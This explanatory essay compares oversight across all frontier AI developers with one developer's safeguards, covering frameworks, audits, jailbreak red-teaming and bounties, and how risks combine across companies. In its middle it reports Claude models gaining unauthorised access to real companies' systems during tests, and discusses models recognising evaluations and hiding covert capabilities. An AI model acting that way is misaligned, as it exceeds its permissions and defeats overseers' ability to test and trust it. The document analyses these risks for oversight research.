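# Oversight of frontier AI across all developers, compared with the safeguards of a single developer

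## Frontier models, their developers and their safeguards

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming and answering scientific questions. A small number of companies build frontier models, and each applies its own safeguards, which are measures to prevent harm from its models and services. Governments and researchers have also begun to ask what the models of all developers can do, how they compare, and whether any public body is in a position to know.

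A developer's safeguards can stop its own model from helping with a covert campaign without stopping the campaign. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from mid-October 2025, when a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's first female prime minister. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI reports that the campaign achieved little. The YouTube videos it could trace had only a handful of views.

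It is less clear what, if anything, replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports mentioned two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local machines as part of a much wider programme of such operations. Axios (2026) reported in *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* that the Takaichi campaign likely used models of this kind too. OpenAI's own account does not name a replacement, and the organisers may not have used one.

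Government testers have made a cleaner comparison by giving several companies' models the same requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with developers, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. GLM-5.2 is an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested with their public safeguards switched on. It also never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

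A company can block a dangerous request on its own service while another company's model answers it, so one company's success does not show that such requests are blocked across the market.

### Models, capability and computing power

A model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that a developer adjusts during training until the network produces useful output. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability existing at the time, including models that trail the leader by a few months. As capabilities improve, today's frontier models will soon be ordinary tools.

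Capability means what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to perform a task, whether or not its developer permits that use. A model's refusal to do something is therefore poor evidence that it can't. Accordingly, CAISI measured what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models could do by using versions without the public products' filters. It used the versions that ordinary customers get when it tested how well the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and several Anthropic models worked.

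Lawmakers often need a simpler measure, and many use training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The former US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 317 years to reach the lower figure. Developers reach it much faster by running very many chips at once.

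Training compute is only a rough guide to capability, but a developer can state the figure before anyone has tested the model. Developers increasingly improve their models after the initial training, for example by letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this shift among the main changes of the preceding year. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a good deal in capability.

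### Open weights, closed weights and internal deployment

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters private, and customers send requests to the model through an app or a programming interface.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training process, although people often call these models "open source". They also point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the decision, because other people will already have copies.

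Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, first offered its model Kimi K3 as a service in July 2026. Within three days, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, which would allow other organisations to host and modify Kimi K3 themselves.

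Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. A company might keep its strongest model for its own researchers, who use it to help build the next one, or might use it to train smaller models for sale. The evaluation group METR assessed the risks from AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

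### Who builds frontier models

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine companies it treats as the leading developers. Five are American: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind (counted with its American parent). Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French. By December 2026, any such list should also include Moonshot AI and Amazon for their open-weight models.

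On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, about three months behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was further back. Rankings vary by skill. In October, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber capability. On both measures, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, a limitation that applies to every public ranking.

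### Four levels at which to judge safety

Whether an AI is safe depends on whether one examines the model alone or the whole system, which includes the model's filters, tools and access rules. In June 2026 Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Zeeb describes in *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on the Program Bench test. Fable 5 has no comparable score because its classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) block the tasks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An assessment of the model alone would miss these differences between the two products.

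In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that even the system is often too narrow a focus, and recommends looking at the whole organisation. His examples include how quickly a company patches its software and whether employees can open work accounts on personal phones. Both affect how easily someone could steal the weights, but neither is a feature of an AI product. A review that begins only when a company is about to launch a product may also miss internal deployment.

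Brundage also mentions levels above the organisation, such as countries and the whole world. The relevant level for overseeing the market is all developers together. The table shows one capability, writing an exploit for a web browser, at each of the four levels.

| Level | What is under examination | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network | Can it write a working exploit for a known browser flaw? |
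| System | The model with its filters, tools and access rules | Can a member of the public get that exploit through an ordinary account? |
| Organisation | The company's security, internal use and conduct | Could a thief copy the weights and run the model without its filters? |
| All developers together | Every available model, and everyone who controls one | Which models anywhere will supply that exploit, and does any public body know? |

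### Safeguards and safety frameworks

Developers apply safeguards at each of the first three levels. They train models to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch dangerous requests or answers that the training misses. Access rules determine who may use a model and how much, from limits on new accounts to the restriction of Mythos 5 to a small group of customers. Developers also monitor use for patterns of abuse and close the accounts responsible, as OpenAI did with the account in the Takaichi case. Security measures protect the weights from theft or tampering.

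Of these safeguards, only refusal training is part of the model's weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can alter it to remove the refusals. The developer's own service may not block much either. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, 2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

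Many companies publish a safety framework, a policy that specifies which capabilities require which safeguards. In most frameworks, the company identifies kinds of severe harm, sets a capability threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and commits to particular measures if a model crosses one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at length. Under the framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At this threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release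 the model.

Twelve developers have published a safety framework, according to *Silent Revision* (September 2026), for which Zhu collected every public version of the documents. The count matches the twelve that METR named in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR found that all twelve policies include measures to limit misuse after deployment and eleven include protection of the model weights, but only nine include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development. Companies often revise their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023.

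None of the twelve is Chinese. In July the Future of Life Institute advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had already promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both among the signatories that had not yet published one. Z.ai helped write the open-weight risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which appeared in November 2026. Z.ai is still not counted among the twelve, because that document offers guidance to developers in general and does not set out what Z.ai will do with its own models.

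Frameworks began as voluntary documents but now have some legal force. California requires large frontier developers to publish one, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must maintain one.

### Developer-level and ecosystem-level properties

Even a strict safety framework, fully followed, concerns only the company that wrote it. It supports a developer-level safety property, meaning a claim about the models, services and conduct of one named developer. Two examples are "OpenAI's public service refuses to plan covert campaigns against politicians" and "No outsider can copy Anthropic's weights". Either claim might be false, but the company can work towards making it true without anyone else's cooperation.

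An ecosystem-level property is a claim about all developers and available models taken together, which no single developer can make true. One example is "No model that the public can obtain will help a novice make a biological weapon". Another is "Some public body knows of every model that can write a working browser exploit". The claim about biological weapons depends on every developer whose models are capable enough to give such help, because one careless release could make it false.

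Ecosystem-level oversight is the ability of some body to know what capabilities exist across developers, compare them, judge their combined risk and act on it. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 covers part of this, as the centre set out to assess the model and compare it with other frontier models from the United States and China. Estimating those models' combined risk and deciding how to respond would be further tasks.

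## What one developer's safeguards can show

A developer can give good evidence about its own safeguards if it makes an exact claim. The claim should specify the models it covers, how people can reach them, the people the safeguards are meant to stop and the period in which it holds. Instead of "Claude is safe", a developer could say, "In February 2026, a person with basic scientific training would have found it very hard to get sustained help towards a known biological weapon from Claude Opus 4.6, using Anthropic's public products." An outsider could test that claim, and changing any of its terms could make it false.

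### How the terms change the claim

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes two levels of protection against the use of the company's models for chemical and biological weapons. Opus 4.6 and other highly capable models have the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), while weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4 have only basic ones. The division rests partly on a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%. With the models' safeguards removed, people using Sonnet 4 scored 42% and people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, although everyone in the Opus 4 group still made critical errors. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it applied them to that model and all later ones of similar or greater ability. A claim that Sonnet 4 is safe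 would therefore depend on the model's limited ability, because the filters that protect Opus 4.6 do not cover it.

The protection a developer's safeguards provide also depends on the route of access. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and that there were around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, many with weak screening. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts using a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and deliberate safety testing explained all but 62 of the rest.

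A claim limited to Anthropic's public products could have been true throughout those eleven months, but a claim about everyone with access would have lacked its main support. The February report, published while the gap was still open, put the number of users exempt from the classifiers at a few hundred, not counting two large arrangements.

Anthropic's assessment of risk also depends on who is trying to cause harm. It rated the risk from individuals and small groups making known weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from moderately resourced teams, some with expert help, trying to make new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic also believes that most attackers would find it difficult to steal the weights of its ASL-3 models, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from this claim.

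Finally, claims go out of date. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the position as of 15 July, so it leaves out Claude Opus 5, which the company released later. Anthropic had also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model working towards ends that its developer would find unacceptable) as very low in February, but raised it to low in August.

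Even with all these terms fixed, "very hard" still needs a definition. Anthropic said in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it could not reliably quantify the risk. It aimed to place significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and did not read its policy as requiring safeguards that always work. It also acknowledged that its protection was weaker where an attacker needed only a little help.

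### One protected service, from request to response

Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to maintain or improve a list of protections against chemical and biological misuse. Some of these protections work before an answer reaches the user, and others work long afterwards.

Suppose a customer asks Opus 4.6 about a dangerous pathogen. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic also uses classifiers, which are separate language models that check the request and the answer in real time. If they detect information that someone would need to carry out an attack, they block it, even if the model has not refused.

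Some customers have good reasons to ask such questions, such as a vaccine laboratory that may need answers the classifiers would block. Anthropic manually checks whether these organisations are legitimate and how well they protect their information, then exempts them. One major life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. A separate government product runs without the classifiers for users with US security clearances. Before November 2025, Anthropic exempted large organisations as a whole, but it now exempts the individual employees who need it. Exemptions make the service useful for legitimate research while the classifiers stay on for everyone else, but they also make safety depend on the honesty of the exempt users and the security of their accounts.

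Red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a safeguard, provides evidence of how well the classifiers work. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards for most questions in a field. It expects a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a trick that works once would be of limited use. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it later deployed might be less robust than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms.

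A bug bounty continues this testing after release. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they report, and by February 2026 the program had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. The bounty can reveal weaknesses that the company's own testers missed, if the people who find them report them.

Threat intelligence is meant to catch some of the problems that nobody reports. Anthropic pays specialist firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked account keys, especially keys from organisations with exemptions. When it learns of a weakness, it can often adjust the classifiers within ten days. The company also looks for misuse on its own service. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude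 AI for possible biological weapons* covers one finding, that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Cases like this are evidence that the company catches some misuse, but they don't show how much it misses.

In 2025 Anthropic planned to run more powerful classifiers on past traffic, partly to measure how often people found jailbreaks. By February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on.

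All these measures run on services that Anthropic controls, or depend on its ability to change those services. They would do little against someone who had stolen a model's weights, so their value depends on keeping the weights secure.

### How outsiders check the claims

Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic itself. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

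Outsiders may be unable to check even a fairly specific claim about a developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic told members of Congress that those safeguards would have prevented the first three incidents it disclosed. The Office of Rep. Casar replied in a follow-up letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate this assurance while Anthropic withheld the logs.

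Auditors could examine a developer's non-public information without publishing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use such information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and that they also judge developers' practices against relevant standards. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

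| Level | What the audit can establish | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
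| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that audit findings expire. A company can change its model or the surrounding software at any time, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each audit's conclusions hold.

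METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August report is an example of what fairly limited access can achieve. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

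The section under review contains eight claims supporting Anthropic's judgement that the risk from misalignment was low. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without revealing it in their visible reasoning or actions). Others are that severe, widespread misalignment would probably have been noticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit harm from other kinds of misalignment. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes many of the other claims would fail if the one about covert capabilities were wrong.

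METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Their agreement is a poor guide to future models, because the main reason for it would weaken as models became more capable.

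METR also came to think that Anthropic's internal monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples in the internal report that the company had withheld from the public version. The cybersecurity tests give this view some independent support. Anthropic first identified about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. Mowshowitz notes that the company discovered the break-ins only in a large retrospective search, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

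METR's access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. It covers the risk that AI could speed up research, including AI research, faster than society could manage. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the review, but METR could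 tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

Some critics think better access does not make METR a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

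METR's record partly answers the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It made criticisms in October and November, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a disagreement but cannot make Anthropic change a safeguard or delay a model.

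### Judging the company as well as the product

Several of these problems would not appear in a test of the finished product, because the contractors used a different route and the break-ins happened during testing. This supports Brundage's argument for judging whole organisations as well as their individual AI systems.

He argues that a large volume of requests about flaws in a piece of open-source software might come from maintainers who want to fix them or from a government agency planning an attack. The requests could look identical to a classifier. Whether anyone at the company investigates who sent them depends on its staff and priorities.

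Brundage's best-known example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's cars detected when their emissions were being tested and behaved differently, producing false results. More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the cheating. Investigators needed to look at the organisation, for instance at whether managers had pressured engineers to cut costs and meet unrealistic deadlines. An AI developer with a strong motive to deceive could likewise show inspectors a different system from the one it uses.

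An AI model may recognise that it is being tested even if nobody at the company intended it to. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than it believes. An honest company could therefore report misleading results. Inspecting the company would help auditors learn how it trained and tested the model, but they would still need better tests of the model itself.

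Brundage also argues that organisations are easier to oversee because their policies change more slowly than their products. This argument is weaker now than when he made it, because Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years. The last was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). An auditor may now have to track changes in both the policy and the product.

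Brundage's remaining arguments are stronger. It is often unclear whether an updated product still counts as the same system, whereas a company has a legal identity and known managers. A company-wide review can also cover internal deployment, as METR's assessment of four companies did in early 2026. Brundage accepts that reviewers must still test individual systems to tell whether a company is following its own policies.

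### Can one careful developer improve the market?

Company-wide audits would make claims about a developer more reliable, but they would not restrain its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a careful company can still influence them by showing that it is possible to build AI responsibly, which raises expectations for the whole industry. He calls this the "race to the top" and believes the effect is much stronger if the company is at the frontier.

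*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's defence of the "race to the top" strategy against the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei lists actions that helped safety and cost the company money, such as strict biological safeguards and support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will accept some costs for safety. To show a race to the top, he would also need evidence that competitors followed.

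Eleven other developers now have a safety framework, which is some evidence that Anthropic's example influenced them. But the Seoul summit and California's law also pushed companies to publish one, so it is difficult to say how much Anthropic's example contributed. It was not enough to make Mistral and Z.ai keep their promises to publish a framework.

The example one developer sets does not bind other developers or the developer itself. Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Either way, a competitor that copied Anthropic's policy today would adopt the weaker commitment.

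A careful developer can still show that a safeguard is practical. Anthropic has run its classifiers on a widely used commercial service, which makes it harder for another company to argue that such filters are impossible and could help a regulator decide what to require. Anthropic does not expect its example to be enough. Its Responsible Scaling Policy separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the industry, and suggests that the best way to implement those recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

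## Why safe products need not make a safe market

Even if every developer adopted strong safeguards and independent auditors confirmed they worked, the market would not necessarily be safe. Many people would conclude that it was, but a whole does not always share the properties of its parts. A wall of light bricks can be very heavy, even though a wall of red bricks is always red. Wrongly inferring that the whole has a property because each part has it is called the fallacy of composition.

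The argument that each developer meets its safety standard, so the market is safe, needs four further premises:

- Every developer whose models could do serious harm has a standard.
- Each standard measures the harm that people want to prevent.
- The small risk that each standard still allows remains small when combined with the risks from other companies.
- Developers' risks are separate, so they don't share a common cause of failure or change in response to one another.

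Not every developer has a standard today, since the leading Chinese companies have not yet published safety frameworks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI removed every risk from its own systems, other companies could still deploy dangerous capabilities. Governments could in principle require every developer to have a standard, but the other three premises could still fail.

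### What a model cannot know about its use

A standard may measure the wrong thing because the harm depends on information the model doesn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use phishing emails as an example. Such an email might warn of a project deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The text is harmless and could come from any office. The harm comes from the attachment, which the person requesting the email need not show the model. To reliably avoid writing phishing emails, a model would therefore have to turn down all requests for emails.

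They make the same argument about biology, where most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work. In the phishing case, the fraud would continue even if every developer passed an honest test of its safeguards and nobody jailbroke a model or broke a rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions. For example, sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse requests for them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where it is used. The two positions overlap, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and training models is useful.

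Narayanan and Kapoor's biology example is weaker now than it was in 2024. They argued that the dangerous information was already on the internet, but in Anthropic's later trial, people using a model without safeguards wrote much better plans for a biological weapon than people with only the internet. However, the trial tested only written plans, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the laboratory work the hard part.

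Their argument also implies a limit on what oversight of the whole market could achieve. A public body with a perfect list of every model's capabilities would still not know how much harm to expect, because that depends partly on defences elsewhere, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) applies similar reasoning to the institutions that use AI, such as an employer whose hiring tool marked down graduates of women's colleges. Terren uses "ecosystem" to mean these surroundings, not the market of developers.

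### How small risks combine

Even if every standard measured the right harm, some risk would remain at each company because no safeguard works every time. The combined risk depends on how the companies' risks are related.

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied a related problem with public goods, which are benefits that everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. Economists had usually added up individual contributions to measure a community's supply of a public good, but Hirshleifer showed that in some cases only the smallest or the largest contribution matters.

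Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. Under total effort, the strength of a wall depends on the combined work of all its builders. Under weakest link, attackers can climb over the wall's lowest point. Under best shot, there are several walls and only the highest one counts. If two builders contribute efforts x₁ and x₂, the city's chance of survival depends on x₁ + x₂ under the first rule, on the smaller of the two under the second, and on the larger under the third.

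*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three rules to AI. It compares the weakest-link case to disease control, because an outbreak in one country can spread to others. Its best-shot case is a technical breakthrough that one group could discover and everyone could use, such as a better way to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification.

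The risks from competing AI developers combine in three ways that partly resemble Hirshleifer's rules. The figures in the examples below are invented.

A person who wants help with a crime can try one provider after another. Suppose that four companies each stop 99% of determined misusers, while a fifth company stops only 50%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five stop the same person is 0.99⁴ × 0.5, or 48%. Someone who tries all five therefore has a 52% chance of getting help from at least one.

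| Change | Failure rate of the four careful companies | Failure rate of the fifth | Chance that someone who tries all five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 52% |
| The careful companies halve their failure rate | 0.5% | 50% | 51% |
| The fifth company matches the others | 1% | 1% | 4.9% |

If four of five companies halved their failure rates, each would have achieved a real improvement, and its auditor could truthfully report it. This would barely affect a misuser, who could still use the fifth company's product. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that gaps between providers exist, although they do not give failure rates of this kind.

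Other harms add up with use. Suppose five companies each answer 10 million requests a month, and one request in a million contributes to a fraud. Each company then contributes to 10 frauds a month, for a total of 50. If one company halves its rate, it prevents five of these frauds even if its competitors do nothing, and the total falls to 45. But if that company also answers three times as many requests, it contributes to 15 frauds instead of 10, and this would still count as progress under a standard based only on the rate.

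*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a more extreme kind of accumulation. Research groups could separately release systems that are not dangerous alone but eventually combine into a dangerous one. The report calls this build-up "AI pollution", and no team would be solely responsible for the result.

For the most severe harms, one failure anywhere is enough. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that a single actor with good intentions might be able to cause a catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With nine developers, it is 8.6%. If the 1% is an annual risk, five developers have a 39.5% chance of at least one disaster over ten years.

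In this example, every company's improvement helps. If one developer halved its own risk, the combined risk would fall from 4.9% to 4.4%. The difficulty is deciding how much risk to allow each company. To keep the combined risk at 1%, each of the five would have to stay at about 0.2%. A regulator that allowed 1% per company without considering the number of companies would accept almost five times the risk it may have intended.

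### When failures are linked

These calculations assume that failures are independent, which is unlikely. The chance of at least one disaster would be 1% if the only possible cause were a flaw that all five developers shared, and 5% if disasters never coincided. The average number of disasters is 0.05 in both cases, but a shared flaw would cause all five at once.

Whether the companies' safeguards tend to fail for the same people matters less in the first example. If everyone who can get past a careful company can also get past the weak fifth one, a misuser's chance of success is 50%. If no misuser can get past more than one company, it is 54%. Both figures are close to the original 52% because the fifth company lets half of all misusers through.

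Real developers could fail together for many reasons. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists similar model designs, overlapping training data, common cloud providers, shared tests and tools, and staff who move between companies. A jailbreak that works against one company's agents might also work against similar systems elsewhere before any company's internal review could respond. Mehta proposes a government coordinator to watch for such patterns, for example the same kind of jailbreak succeeding at two or more companies, because a single company would see only its own part of the pattern. Mehta acknowledges that the measurements needed to do this well do not yet exist.

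Checks can share weaknesses too. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI can produce false confidence if the systems have the same blind spots. Models working together can also pass on mistakes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes cascades in which an early judgement spreads through a group whether or not it is correct. Tests of single models can also miss tasks that someone divides among several. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately can sometimes reach it together.

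Little research on these problems connects the fields of AI safety and AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found only six papers bridging the two fields on the idea that individual safety does not establish collective safety, fewer than for any other theme in the review.

### How companies respond to one another

The risk at one company can also depend on what other companies decide to do. Economists worry about free riding, in which people benefit from others' contributions while making little effort themselves. In theory this should be less of a problem when the weakest link decides the outcome, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly supported this prediction, along with the prediction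 that free riding would be worst under the best-shot rule, where the largest single contribution decides the outcome.

This would be encouraging for AI if a careless developer suffered most of the harm it caused. In Varian's model, safety under the weakest-link rule depends on the participant who gains least from safety relative to its cost. Adding participants tends to make the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very expensive. The problem comes from differences between participants, since identical participants would choose the best level of safety without outside pressure.

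AI developers may not pay for most of the damage they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, yet each developer has a strong incentive to cut corners because its competitors would bear much of the cost. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model of AI agents in finance, where firms whose failures can spread to others spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows the further those failures can spread.

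Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which groups had to invest together to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players did not know where the dangerous threshold was, investment collapsed, even among those who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. Mengesha argues that AI developers are in a similar position, because they disagree about how much risk is unacceptable and do not know how others would respond to a warning.

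Regulation can make these incentives worse if it applies to only some of the companies involved. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. It calls a rule "weak" if it requires no more safety than the companies would have reached without it. A weak rule for the second company alone can lead the first to cut its own safety work by more than the second adds. The final product is then less safe than it would have been with no rule. One of the researchers explained the result in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*.

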